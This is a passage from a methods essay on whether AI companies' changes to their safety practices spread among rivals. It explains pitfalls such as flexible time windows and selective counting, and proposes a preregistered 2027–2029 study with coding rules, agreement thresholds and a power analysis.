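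Flexible time windows cause a similar problem, because a long enough window can make rivals appear to follow a first mover when they changed by chance. Suppose five rivals each weaken some practice about once a year, at random. The chance that at least one of them does so after any given date is 34% within 30 days, 71% within 90 days and 92% within 180 days.

Counting only the rivals that followed makes it even easier to mistake chance for a pattern. If two of the five weaken a practice within 90 days, an article can name both and call it a pattern, but at the same random rate, two or more would weaken it 30% of the time. The article should also say what the other three did, particularly if one of them became stricter.

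### A study to register in advance

A study of future events would avoid most of these problems, because nobody could choose the cases by their outcomes. It could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from 2027 to 2029, with the following rules published before it starts. The events of 2023 to 2026 would serve only to train the coders.

| Part of the study | Rule |
|---|---|
| Practices | Eight: conditions for pausing, danger thresholds, required safeguards, length of testing, outside testing, timing of system cards, monitoring of internal models, incident reporting |
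| Event log | Save every relevant company document monthly and log every change, with the date it became public and the earliest date rivals could have known of it |
| Coding | Two coders separately mark each change as weaker, neutral or stricter; a third settles disagreements |
| Trigger | Any change marked weaker or stricter, unless a rival has changed the same practice in the previous 120 days |
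| Time windows | Days 8 to 120 after rivals could have known, compared with an equal period before |
| Controls | The other seven practices at the same rivals, plus a separate log of laws, joint pledges, incidents and new methods |

The coders would see only the old and new wording, in random order, with company names and dates removed. They should also guess which company wrote each passage, so that the study can report how often they identified it correctly. The study would drop any practice for which the coders' agreement fell below a kappa of 0.7. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two coders agree 85% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.7.

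The main analysis excludes the first week after a trigger because a rival could hardly have planned and approved a real change so quickly. Pledges made in that week are listed separately. The main analysis also excludes any case where a law or joint pledge sets a deadline for the practice within the window. The person who decides which cases meet this rule should not know what the rivals did. Length of testing is the hardest practice to observe. Companies could deposit dated test schedules with an outside auditor, who would open them when the study ends. Without those schedules, the study would have to leave that practice out.

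The main result would be a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose there are 20 triggers with four rivals each, making 80 cases. If rivals change the same practice in the same direction in 6 cases before the trigger and 14 after it, the rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. If the rate for the other seven practices rises by two points over the same periods, the estimated effect is 10 minus 2, or 8 percentage points. A permutation test would keep every date fixed and randomly reassign which practice each trigger concerned, so a shock that affected all eight practices equally would affect the real and reshuffled results alike. The study would report the weakening and strengthening of practices both separately and together.

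The researchers should also state beforehand what would count against contagion. One reasonable rule is that the top of the 90% confidence interval must fall below 10 percentage points, which is 0.4 extra reactions per trigger. They would have to report an interval containing both zero and ten as inconclusive.

Twenty triggers probably wouldn't be enough. If rivals change a given practice in about 8% of windows anyway, and the four rivals' reactions have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 6 points. Even with no contagion, the study would meet its own rule slightly less than half the time. It would need about 50 triggers to have an 80% chance of meeting the rule. If each of the five companies supplied two a year, that would take five years of records instead of three, and the study could still rule out only fairly strong contagion.
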